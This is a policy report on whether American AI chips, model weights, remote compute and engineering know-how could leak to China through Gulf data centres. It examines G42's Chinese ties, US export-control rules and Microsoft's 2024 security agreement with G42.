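# Could American AI reach China through the Gulf? Cloud access, engineers and the protection of model weights

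## What could leak from an AI data centre abroad

An AI data centre is one or more buildings that hold thousands of specialised processors and the power supply, cooling and networks they need. American companies are putting some of their largest foreign data centres in the Gulf, above all in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, the largest of its kind outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The UAE hosts American troops, but its largest trading partner is China. Critics in Washington fear that computing power, trained models or expertise that the United States withholds from China could reach the Chinese state and army through Abu Dhabi.

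### Models, chips and rented computers

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its output. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, this can occupy tens of thousands of processors for months. The finished weights fit on a handful of storage drives, and anyone who copies them and has suitable computers can run the model. Running a model, known as inference, takes little computing per answer, but a popular service gives so many answers that the total can exceed the computing used in training.

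Both jobs need chips that do many calculations at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). American firms such as Nvidia design the chips, and foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan make them (Dent and Rumley, 2024, *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*). In this report, "advanced chips" means the most powerful ones, whose export the United States restricts.

Many users of advanced chips do not own them. They rent processing capacity, called compute, from a cloud provider that buys the chips. They send programs and data over a network and get results back. Customers may use this remote access from another country, so a chip's location is a poor guide to who is using it.

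### Why the Gulf

The UAE's main attraction is electricity. American data centres have trouble getting enough of it, and the UAE expects a surplus. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a Washington think tank's account of a research trip in late 2024, cites a forecast by the consultancy PwC that the country will be able to generate 26.6 gigawatts in 2030 and will consume 21.2. A tenth of that surplus would power roughly 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard AI processor at the time. But the forecast predates the Abu Dhabi campus, which at full size would use nearly all of the surplus.

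The UAE also builds fast. It connected four nuclear reactors to its grid within 12 years of breaking ground on the first, while two recent reactors at the Vogtle plant in the American state of Georgia took 14 years. Khazna, a data-centre builder that the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 controls, planned to finish a 100-megawatt site in 15 to 18 months.

It is less clear whether the UAE builds more cheaply. The reported price of that site, $272 million, comes to under $3 million per megawatt, but Khazna's chief executive gave an average of $8 million to $12 million per megawatt for a group of its new centres, and the American average is $10 million to $11 million. The UAE has plenty of money to invest in any case. CSIS expected MGX, an Emirati investment vehicle for AI, to reach $100 billion in assets.

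War has since made the region less attractive. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), Emirati officials were considering air defences, underground halls and several dispersed sites instead of one campus. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned.

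### Five routes

"American AI leaking to China" can mean five quite different losses, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another.

The chips themselves could end up in China. A front company could order servers for a data centre in the Gulf and ship them on, or someone could remove them after delivery. The recipient would own the computing capacity and could use it for any purpose without explaining it to anyone. Washington would have little hope of getting the hardware back, though the loss would shrink over time as chips fail and newer generations outperform them. Servers are also bulky and countable, so an inspector can notice that some are missing. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* reported that the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where each advanced chip is.

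A Chinese company, or a firm acting for one, can rent time on the chips remotely and use them to train or run its own models. The chips stay in the data centre, so an inspector who counted the servers would find none missing. The provider can end the arrangement immediately by closing the account, but the customer keeps whatever it has already downloaded, including, for example, a model it trained over three months of rented time.

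Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished product of a training run without paying for the run, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals or to suit a military task. Copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can recall a copy. The damage is limited because the model ages as better ones appear and because the thief needs chips to run it on a large scale. Weights can be stolen only from a data centre that holds them. A data centre that serves an American company's model to local users normally has to hold a copy. One that only rents out bare computing capacity does not, although its customers may bring weights of their own.

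Know-how can leak through the people who work at a data centre. Engineers at a large site learn how to connect and cool tens of thousands of chips and how to keep a long training run going when some of them fail. If a developer trains its models there, they may also learn parts of its methods. Anyone who hires or recruits these engineers gets better at using the chips they already have, and that knowledge can't be taken back. But each engineer knows only a part, the knowledge goes out of date quickly, and much of it is close to what any experienced engineer takes from job to job. American law treats some disclosures of such knowledge as exports in their own right, called deemed reexports.

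The last route is distillation, in which someone puts a very large number of questions to an American model and trains a weaker model on the answers. The resulting model has some of the original's abilities and costs much less to develop. The provider can block the accounts once it notices the pattern, but it cannot withdraw answers it has already sent. Distillation hardly depends on where the data centre is, since a customer can put the same questions to a server in Virginia. A Gulf site adds to the risk only if a local reseller checks its customers less carefully than the American company would.

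One route can also make another more useful. Stolen weights are more useful to someone who can rent the chips to run them, and smuggled chips to someone who has hired people able to operate them.

### How American export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Its main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology. The EAR sort these items into numbered categories, and advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them fall mostly under 3A090 and 4A090. The rules apply when someone sends such an item out of the United States, sends it from one foreign country to another (a reexport), or transfers it to someone else within a foreign country.

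The sender may need a licence, depending on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others with a presumption of approval or denial. Dent and Rumley, writing for the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, list four options for the Gulf, from least to most strict: no controls, licences that BIS normally grants, licences that it normally refuses unless the buyer meets set safeguards, and a ban. Most of the argument since then has been about the two middle options and what the safeguards should be.

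BIS can attach conditions to a licence, which let it keep some control over a chip after delivery. According to CSIS's summary of G42's documents, the American licence requirements include inspections, record-keeping, computer security monitoring and reporting any breach to BIS. Applicants may also have to certify facts in advance. A January 2026 rule required sellers of certain chips below a performance limit to certify that the sale would not delay orders from customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

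American export rules treat a country largely according to its country group. Group D:5 contains the countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Group D:4 covers countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and A:5 contains favoured partners eligible for more licence exceptions. The UAE was in D:4 when the CSIS delegation visited, and one official there complained of being "grouped with our crazy neighbors". In July 2026 BIS moved it to A:5 through a rule published in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Advanced chips for the UAE still need a licence unless every recipient is part of the Emirati government or on a list of approved companies.

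Under country-group rules, a chip's destination decides whether the seller needs a licence. Such rules are simple to apply, but they burden harmless buyers in listed countries and miss harmful ones in unlisted countries. Since November 2023, a separate rule based on the user has required a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, wherever the company's facility is. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Dubai therefore counts as Chinese. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this rule still held, after exporters had asked. As the legal news service Mondaq pointed out, sellers now have to find out who owns their customer as well as where it is, and owners who want to hide can make that hard.

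Neither sort of rule covered customers who only log in, because export law governs the movement of items and someone who rents time on a chip receives no item. IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) quotes Congressman Josh Gottheimer on adversaries "simply renting what they can't buy". BIS closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller now needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere abroad if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China. The licence requirement still applies to the shipment, but it now depends on who the data centre's customers are. BIS (2026) presented the change as bringing remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

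### The argument against building there

The critics rarely state their case in full. Set out step by step, it goes like this:

1. Advanced AI gives a state that has it a military and intelligence advantage.
2. China is short of the advanced chips it needs to train and run such AI.
3. The state that hosts the data centre has close ties to China.
4. The United States has less control over a data centre abroad than over one at home.
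5. The existing safeguards do not make up for that weaker control.

From these it follows that large American data centres in the Gulf could hand China's state and army an advantage they would otherwise lack.

It is hard to dispute that AI brings some military advantage, and an Emirati official readily agreed when speaking to the CSIS delegation. The claim that this advantage will be decisive is a forecast. The size of the loss from a leak also depends on what China can already do for itself. By early 2025 an executive at a leading American AI company was telling a CSIS author that the supposed 18-month lead over Chinese firms was "clearly wrong". Useful evidence would show what a Chinese military or intelligence unit can do with an American model, or with American chips, that it cannot do with Chinese ones. The smaller that difference, the less a stolen model is worth, though extra chips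 would be useful even if there were none.

China is short of chips, though the shortage may be temporary. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* says Chinese firms are limited in how many chips they can make and how good those chips are, because the United States and its partners also restrict the sale of chipmaking tools. In November 2026, several Chinese companies expected Washington to restrict remote access and hurried to reserve Nvidia capacity in other countries, according to International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026), which drew on a Reuters report with three unnamed sources. This also suggests a shortage of Chinese chips, though the companies may also prefer Nvidia's products. Figures for Chinese chip output and the price of computing time inside China would show how long the shortage is likely to last.

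The UAE has publicly documented ties to China. Non-oil trade between the two came to $82 billion in 2023 by Emirati estimates, and their air forces exercised together in Xinjiang in July 2024. These ties don't show that the UAE would pass on American technology, and it has a strong reason not to, since it would risk its supply of American chips. Officials told the CSIS delegation that they accepted a separation from China in AI, though one called a complete break with China "anathema". (The Emirati government paid some of the delegation's travel costs, but not for the research or writing.) BIS justified its July 2026 rule by citing the UAE's export control system and its military cooperation against Iran. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research organisation RAND, told Axios he expected the Gulf states to keep "hedging their bets". Records of where controlled goods went, and of what Emirati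 authorities did when someone tried to divert them, would be much better evidence than promises from either side.

The premise that control is weaker abroad varies most from route to route. For physical access it is almost self-evident, since American police cannot search a building in Abu Dhabi without Emirati consent, while the host government can enter when it likes. For remote access it is doubtful, and control may even be weaker in the United States. The November 2026 rule covers exports, and a chip that stays in the United States is not an export. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department under both Biden and Trump had let Chinese companies use Nvidia hardware in data centres on American soil. Senator Tom Cotton objected in a letter to the Treasury secretary that location should not decide whether the safeguards apply (CBS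 News, *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms*). Under current law, a Chinese company renting a large number of advanced chips faces an export rule in Abu Dhabi that it does not face in Texas.

The whole conclusion rests on a judgement that the safeguards are inadequate. CSIS researchers toured a data centre that G42 had built for Microsoft and found measures consistent with normal commercial practice, which is mainly meant to protect privacy and stop criminals. They doubted that these measures would keep out a determined state, but they had the same doubt about American sites. Enforcement is also weak. American Security Project's *The United States’ Precarious AI Strategy in the Middle East* reports that BIS lost staff and $20 million of its budget in 2025, and if nobody checks a licence condition, compliance depends on the company's good faith. Independent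 attempts to break in, audits of customer lists and published inspection records would all help test whether the safeguards are adequate. The absence of known leaks is only weak evidence that they are, because a copied model or a disguised customer may leave no visible trace.

Someone could accept all five premises and still favour building in the Gulf, usually because they think China would otherwise supply the region itself and gain influence and data there. Microsoft executives made this case to the CSIS delegation, and the American Security Project argues that broad export controls had already ceded ground to Beijing. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the second premise. If China cannot make enough advanced chips for its own companies, it can hardly fill gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi. If it can fill them, the chips that might leak from there matter less.

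## G42 and its Chinese connections

Much of the suspicion about American AI in the Gulf began with G42, a company founded in Abu Dhabi in 2018. It develops AI models, runs data centres and has businesses in health care, mapping and police software. For years it used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company under American sanctions, and it held shares in Chinese technology firms. American officials feared that their country's technology would reach China through G42, and some came to believe that G42's own technology had already helped the Chinese air force.

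The evidence for these claims varies a lot in quality. Some are documented in corporate records or in public statements by named people. Others are reported by journalists or researchers who relied on unnamed sources. The rest are inferred, and other explanations may fit the same facts.

### Owner and chief executive

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, is G42's chairman and controlling shareholder, according to *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment in UAE AI* (Lim, 2024). G42's parent company is his private investment firm, Royal Group. Any Emirati inquiry into a leak from G42 would therefore concern a company that the country's top security official controls. Other investors include the Emirati sovereign fund Mubadala, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and, since 2024, Microsoft.

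G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was born in China, studied in the United States and became chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a software company in Virginia. In 2015 he took over Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance firm DarkMatter. DarkMatter had hired former American intelligence officials to build a system that the Emirati authorities later used to spy on their opponents, according to a Reuters investigation cited by The Wire China, a business magazine. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed much of it. Xiao has since given up his American citizenship and become an Emirati citizen.

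Xiao's change of citizenship, often mentioned in accounts of G42, is poor evidence of loyalty to China, since he became a citizen of the UAE, whose national security adviser employs him. It also means that American rules on what US citizens may do abroad no longer bind him. His business posts in China are better evidence of his ties there. Corporate records examined by The Wire China list him as executive director of Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary, opened in 2015, and as vice chairman of HeyGears, a 3D-printing company in Guangzhou in which G42 invested. These posts document commercial ties to China, but any service to the Chinese state would be an inference.

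### Servers, shares and subsidiaries

*'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reported that Huawei had supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment. G42 did not deny it, and Talal Al Kaissi, one of its senior executives, spoke of moving away from a "legacy technology supplier that included Chinese hardware". The relationship went beyond buying servers. In 2017, before the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei, Pegasus agreed to develop smart-city and public-safety technology with the company.

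Equipment can create a risk of leaks because suppliers usually keep sending software updates, and often technicians, after delivery. A hostile supplier could use either to get into the network. Nobody has publicly shown that Huawei did this at G42, but an American company thinking of putting its models in the same building would have had good reason to want Huawei's servers removed.

G42 also had two subsidiaries in China, both run by its chief investment officer, Zhang Xiaoping. Zhang had been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI firm that the United States sanctioned in 2019 for allegedly helping to monitor the Uyghur minority. G42's $10 billion investment arm, 42XFund, took a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and invested in a subsidiary of the online retailer JD.com. G42 also ran a Covid vaccine trial with the state-owned Sinopharm and announced a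 joint testing laboratory with the genomics company BGI. The US government sanctioned three BGI units in March 2023.

It is less clear how much of this work concerned AI. Confino wrote that a notable portion was AI research, but Xiao told the Financial Times that G42 had never had "deep AI research relationships" with Chinese firms because they were not leaders in the field (quoted in The Blaze, *AI firm says it will stop partnering with Chinese companies after US intelligence warnings*). The records support something between these two accounts. Presight, a G42 company that sells AI systems to governments and police forces, signed a cooperation agreement on AI and big data with the Singapore arm of Tongdun, a Chinese firm. The agreement was commercial and needn't have involved any research.

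### What Washington suspected in 2023

The New York Times made the American concerns about G42 public on 27 November 2023. Officials feared that advanced American technology could reach Chinese companies or the Chinese government through G42, according to The Decoder's summary of the article, *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. Two officials familiar with intelligence reports added that the genetic data of millions of Americans and others might reach Beijing through G42's Chinese partners. The CIA had also written a classified profile of Xiao, but the newspaper did not learn its conclusions.

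Fortune (2023) noted that the officials spoke on background, so the intelligence is graded as reported. It was also a warning about what could happen, and the public accounts of the article mention no shipment, file or dataset that had gone to China.

Xiao answered at a conference in Abu Dhabi two days later. He said that G42 kept partners' data safe and took responsibility for any data American companies shared with it. He added that when data or models reach a customer, "you don't have that type of control anymore". Any cloud provider could have said the same, and the remark is close to the critics' worry about remote access.

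In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. He wrote that Xiao "operates and is affiliated with" a network of companies that materially support China's military-civil fusion, the policy of putting civilian technology to military use. Seven of the 13 were DarkMatter or Pegasus companies or the Chinese firm behind ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government reportedly used for spying.

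The letter documents what the committee believed. Gallagher based its central claim about Xiao's network on "documents reviewed by the Committee", which the letter does not reproduce. For much of the rest he cited the press, including the New York Times article and The Wire China, so the letter is only partly independent of them. He argued that export controls would be weakened if Huawei could get advanced hardware or cloud computing through partners such as G42, but he gave no example of this happening.

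In its public summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the committee went further than in the letter on one point, accusing a scientist with ties to G42-linked companies of stealing American military-funded research from a university in Los Angeles. In the letter, the committee said he had worked on such research while enrolled in a Chinese state recruitment programme, which is a serious conflict of interest but not theft.

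### Breaking with China

By the time of Gallagher's letter, G42 had publicly promised to change. In December 2023, Xiao told the Financial Times that the company would phase out Huawei hardware, saying, "We cannot work with both sides." It is harder to establish whether G42 kept its promise.

A G42 representative told the CSIS delegation in late 2024 that the company had scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Another admitted that much of it had already lost a good part of its value. Microsoft officials said that their staff had visited G42 sites and watched workers remove and discard Huawei equipment. Both companies had an interest in showing that the equipment was gone, since Microsoft had by then invested in G42. But Microsoft also had its own technology at stake, and its staff's eyewitness account is better evidence than a press release. Tarun Chhabra, a White House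 technology adviser, also said publicly in June 2024 that Microsoft's arrival had pushed Huawei out, though he did not list the equipment removed.

The Wall Street Journal later valued the Huawei equipment that G42 removed at only $150 million. The two figures may not be comparable, because the larger one covers all Chinese hardware, perhaps at its original price, while the smaller one covers only Huawei equipment, possibly just what remained at a late stage. But the larger figure is more than ten times the smaller, which makes it a poor measure of how much G42 gave up.

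A G42 representative told CSIS that the company had "willingly" sold its holdings in ByteDance and two Chinese hardware makers, xFusion and Honor, in November 2023. In February 2024, G42's 42XFund said that it had "divested from all its investments in China", according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. Two unnamed people told the newspaper that this included ByteDance, but the fund would not discuss individual sales or name the buyers.

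Five months later, Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi Investment Firm Lunate Takes On AI Firm G42's China Fund* (2024) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Lunate had taken over the management of 42XFund. It described the fund as still having stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. If that was right, the fund still held investments in July that it said in February it had sold. Perhaps "divested" meant only that G42 had handed the fund to a sister company. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, a conglomerate that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. His firm Royal Group, which is G42's parent, owns most of that conglomerate.

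CSIS concluded that the transfer looked more like a reorganisation than a true divestment, an inference that the ownership chain strongly supports. It is unknown how far the transfer broke a promise, because G42's 2023 agreement with the Biden administration was secret and Bloomberg could not establish its terms on the Chinese assets. CSIS also pointed to a Lunate fund that tracks Chinese shares such as Alibaba and Xiaomi, but this is weak evidence because investors anywhere can buy such a fund.

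Washington wanted G42 out of Chinese companies so that G42's owner would have a smaller stake in their success. Moving its small ByteDance shareholding to another of the owner's firms leaves that stake unchanged. The shareholding is not a way to pass chips or model weights to ByteDance, but the transfer gives American officials reason to read future assurances about ownership closely.

### The CIA officer

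According to *The CIA Operative Who Spied on the U.A.E*, published by The Wall Street Journal in July 2026, the CIA sent Jonny Gannon, an officer with more than two decades' service, to Abu Dhabi in 2023 to make its own assessment of G42.

Nasha Niva's *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American super-technologies*, a detailed summary of the Journal's account, starts with a visit that spring by Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department. Estevez told Sheikh Tahnoon to choose between American and Chinese technology. In June American officials gave the sheikh a list of demands, including an independent audit of G42's break with its Chinese partners, and he agreed. Estevez later concluded that the company was keeping its commitments. Others in the administration were unconvinced, and the White House turned to the CIA.

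Gannon worked under diplomatic cover at the American embassy. He examined G42's leadership, technology partnerships and security practices, according to The Jerusalem Post. He also acted as a go-between, telling the sheikh for more than six months what G42 would have to do to get American chips. When American intelligence found facts that contradicted Xiao's promises, Gannon informally told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon went away. G42 removed the $150 million of Huawei equipment during this period.

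This is the best public evidence that somebody outside G42 checked its conduct. The checks found broken promises and led to corrections, as a working safeguard should. But each warning also showed G42 what American intelligence could see. A company that wanted to hide something would have learned where to hide it, so the later absence of problems is less reassuring. No published account shows that G42 used the warnings this way.

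Gannon's conclusions did not settle the matter in Washington either. Supporters of cooperation on the National Security Council distrusted the CIA's analysts and asked for Gannon's personal opinion instead, which suggests that the analysts were more sceptical than Gannon, the agency's man in Abu Dhabi. Gannon has since left the CIA and helps to connect American companies with Emirati officials, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path To Advanced AI Chips*. His later work is a reason to want the analysts' version too, though it doesn't discredit his assessment. This account rests on press reporting, and the assessment itself remains secret.

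### The missile allegation

The most serious claim against G42 concerns events before any of these promises. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *China used Emirati tech to upgrade missiles, Biden spies claimed* (Sevastopulo, 2025), that American spy agencies had obtained intelligence in 2022 that the UAE had given technology to Huawei. The agencies believed China then used it to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. All the sources were unnamed, and the article was inconsistent about how many there were.

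| Part of the account | Sources |
|---|---|
| Technology from G42 went into upgrades of long-range missiles fired from fighter jets | Six people familiar with the intelligence |
| The technology went to Huawei | Two of those six |
| The missiles were the PL-15 and PL-17 | Two, one of whom also named Huawei |
| The technology involved software to optimise the missiles' flight | Two people |
| The UAE appeared to be moving closer to China at the time | Another six people |
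| G42 knew of the military use | Not established; officials disagreed |

Six sources is a lot for a story about secret intelligence. Their accounts are good evidence that the intelligence existed and was roughly as described, but weaker evidence that it was true, because all six may have been describing the same few reports. The information worried many officials, though a few were more cautious about it.

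The claim is technically plausible. A missile that climbs into thin air and glides down loses less speed to drag, so better flight software can add range without a new motor. G42 has also worked in aeronautics and satellite technology. But Chinese accounts credit the PL-15's development to an engineering team led by Fan Huitao, Zhang reported in *This Chinese scientist boosts range of PL-15 missiles* (South China Morning Post, January 2026). That doesn't rule out foreign software, which a Chinese state agency would be unlikely to disclose.

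G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory" and questioned the motives of the sources. It also called the idea of a leak to Huawei, its supplier at the time, "factually baseless". But a supplier can also receive technology, especially under a joint-development agreement like the one Pegasus had signed. Huawei called the claim "entirely untrue" and said no technology from G42 had ended up in such a use. William Burns, the CIA director in 2022, declined to comment. Sevastopulo found no evidence that the transfer would have broken any law.

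Two later reports cite the Financial Times for details that are not in its article. FDD's *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), a brief by a Washington research institute, says the transfer reportedly included components to improve the missiles' targeting. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a 2026 staff report on the Trump family's business with Sheikh Tahnoon, says intelligence officials had reportedly caught G42 providing "U.S. technology". The second detail matters a great deal. If the software was American, G42 may have diverted controlled technology. If it was G42's own, sharing it with a Chinese partner is worrying for other reasons but is not a breach of American trust in the same sense.

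### The UAE's other ties to China

The intelligence about the missiles arrived while American agencies were watching the broader military relationship between China and the UAE. Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE* reports, citing two former senior officials, that the agencies concluded around 2020 that Chinese soldiers were staying at Zayed Military City, an Emirati base in Abu Dhabi. The Americans had asked to enter part of the base and been refused. Neither official would say how the agencies reached their conclusion or what the soldiers were doing there, so readers can't judge whether the conclusion was sound.

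The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that China had begun work on a military port near Abu Dhabi and that the UAE had stopped it at Washington's request. Leaked American documents later indicated that the work had resumed. These accounts also rest on intelligence, but the diplomatic consequences are documented. The sale of American F-35 fighters to the UAE stalled, and in August 2022 Barbara Leaf, the State Department's top Middle East official, told senators that "a list of things" about the UAE's ties to China had held it up.

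The state-owned telecoms company e& still works with Huawei, though G42 may have stopped. In February 2024, e& signed a new agreement with Huawei to make its networks, including data centres, more energy-efficient. As of 2021, e& owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the G42-controlled company that builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE. CSIS found it unclear whether the Huawei work could affect sites that American companies use. A year after the agreement, 140 senior Emirati officials travelled to China to discuss investment, including in new technologies, according to *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025).

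None of this shows a transfer of American AI. *China and the Middle East* (2024), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says only that controlled technology "may" be passing to China in this way. The ties show that a promise by G42 covers only one company, while the UAE deals with China through many others.

### From missile software to chips and weights

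If true, the missile allegation is more relevant to the transfer of know-how and model weights, and to remote access, where an army can use services bought by a civilian company. It would be little evidence of a smuggling risk, because software is far easier to pass on than servers.

The circumstances have changed since 2022, though. Huawei was then an open partner of G42, and as far as anyone has shown, no American licence barred G42 from sharing its own software with Huawei. G42 now depends on American chips and would risk losing them if it broke a licence condition. A company that shared its software with a lawful partner might well refuse to take that risk. The earlier case is therefore better evidence of how G42 acts when no rule stops it than of how it would act under a licence.

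How long that restraint lasts depends partly on whether American technology stays ahead of China's. Emirati officials repeatedly told the CSIS delegation that they were willing to separate from China in AI mainly because they thought American technology was better. Adamson infers that the UAE is keeping open the possibility of siding with China if that changes. No official said this, but their reasoning supports the inference.

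FDD called G42's role in the transfer unconfirmed but still urged the Trump administration to review the intelligence and consider suspending technology transfers to the UAE. Waiting for proof can be a mistake when a loss is irreversible, as it is with copied weights. But the article made public what the Biden administration had known for three years. According to Sevastopulo, the intelligence set off a fierce debate about whether to cooperate more with the UAE on AI if it agreed to stop working with China. The administration chose to cooperate on conditions. Its officials had seen the intelligence itself and evidently thought the risk was manageable, or at least smaller than the risk of leaving the UAE to Beijing.

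Whether G42 knew that its technology would end up in missiles is unresolved, and the answer affects which safeguards could work. If it did not know, it failed to check adequately, and stricter know-your-customer checks could help. If it did know, G42's own checks on its customers would offer little protection, and someone independent of the company would have to control access to the chips and the weights.

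## Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42

In April 2024, four months after G42's chief executive promised to drop Huawei, Microsoft paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft (2024) announced the purchase along with a binding agreement on security. It was in effect vouching for a partner that many in Washington distrusted because of its Chinese connections.

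G42's executives told the CSIS delegation that they had wanted a partnership, not capital. Microsoft's leaders decided to invest after seeing G42's plan for a data centre in Kenya. They hoped G42 would help them sell cloud services in Africa, Central Asia and the Middle East.

### A board seat and a private contract

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board and still sat on it in September 2026, according to Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). A director can normally see a company's accounts and question its executives, so Microsoft should learn things about G42 that an ordinary supplier would not. But Sheikh Tahnoon controls the company, and Smith alone cannot outvote him. Microsoft's investment also gives it a reason to want G42 to grow, which is in tension with policing it.

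The security terms are in the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which, despite its name, is a contract between the two companies. Each company gives assurances to its own government, but Reuters' *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* reported in May 2024 that the two governments had no direct agreement on transferring the technology. Microsoft (2025) later said that the contract covers cybersecurity, physical security, export rules, technology transfer, data handling, responsible AI and customer checks, and that both companies must at least match American standards in all these areas.

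If G42 breaks the agreement, Microsoft can impose financial penalties and enforce them through arbitration in London. It would not have to rely on Emirati courts, and it could seize G42's assets in many countries. But penalties cannot recover a model that has already been copied, and Microsoft would have to bring the case against a company it partly owns and wants as a customer. The US government is not a party to the contract, so its power over G42 comes mainly from export licences.

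Neither company published the text. What is known comes from their announcements, from interviews and from press reports that CSIS summarised.

| Subject | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | G42 must find out who uses Microsoft's technology and must not let Chinese firms train AI models with it | How G42 checks who owns a customer, and whether Chinese firms may run finished models |
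| Use by the state | G42 may not use Microsoft's services or chips for surveillance, and needs permission to share them with other governments or militaries | How Microsoft would detect a breach |
| Penalties | Microsoft can fine G42 and go to arbitration in London | The amounts, and what triggers them |
| Model weights | A second phase could include their export | Which models, when, and with what protection |
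| American approval | The companies consulted both governments | What conditions Washington set |

The first row matters most for remote access. The ban that Microsoft executives described covers training, but an army or intelligence agency could also benefit from running a model that someone else has trained.

### The second phase

In the first phase, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42, which would use Azure much as other customers do. Those customers could try to distil a model, but they never hold its weights.

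Smith told Reuters that the deal could move to a second phase, with no firm timetable, in which Microsoft would export crucial components such as model weights. The Japan Times (2024) described this phase as transferring export-restricted chips as well as weights. Smith's remarks do not specify who would have held the weights. A copy on a server that Microsoft runs in Abu Dhabi is exposed to thieves and to the Emirati state. If Microsoft handed a copy to G42, its security would also depend on G42's honesty. The protective measures Smith discussed suggest that he had Microsoft-run servers in mind.

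In May 2024 Microsoft needed a licence to send advanced chips to the UAE, but no regulation restricted the export of AI models. A bipartisan group in Congress was advancing a bill to give officials explicit power over such exports. Smith called the provisions for the commerce secretary's approval "informal", though he added that with Gina Raimondo "one knows pretty clearly whether she approves or rejects something". Microsoft had good reason to listen to her, since her department could refuse its chip licences. But an informal understanding can lapse when the secretary changes, and outsiders can't check whether anyone kept to it.

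### The vault within a vault

A company can encrypt weights while they are stored on a drive or sent over a network. But a chip normally needs the weights in readable form to compute with them, so a readable copy sits in the server's memory while the model runs. An administrator with enough control over the server, or a technician who can attach a device to it, might be able to copy the weights. Smith estimated that promising ways to keep weights encrypted during use were at least a year away.

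He said Microsoft had considered a "vault within a vault" as an alternative. The AI chips and weights would be kept in a physically separate part of the data centre, with restrictions on who could enter. The building's ordinary fences, guards and locked doors would form the outer vault. An engineer repairing the cooling system could then work in the building without reaching the servers that hold a model.

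This was one of several options, and Smith's published remarks don't cover design details such as who would hold the keys, how the inner area would connect to outside networks and who would supervise the administrators. The network connection is a particular difficulty because a server that answers customers' questions can't be cut off completely, and an attacker who got in over the network would bypass both sets of doors.

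G42 seems to have built something similar. In September 2024 the news site Semafor reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that G42's data centres keep the computing servers physically separate from other systems, including security cameras and cooling. This makes it harder for attackers to reach the servers through a poorly protected camera or cooling controller, as they sometimes do. The centres also use encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, an American government standard. That would make a stolen drive hard to read, but a readable copy would remain in memory.

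Physical separation mainly protects against theft by people inside the building. It does not stop a customer from renting computing time under a false name or distilling a model by asking it questions. It would also offer little protection if the Emirati authorities ordered Microsoft's staff to open the doors.

### McCaul and Moolenaar's objections

Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters in May 2024 that Congress had still not received a comprehensive briefing on the deal. He doubted that the right safeguards against Chinese espionage were in place. On 10 July he and John Moolenaar, who had succeeded Gallagher as chairman of the House's China committee, wrote to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser.

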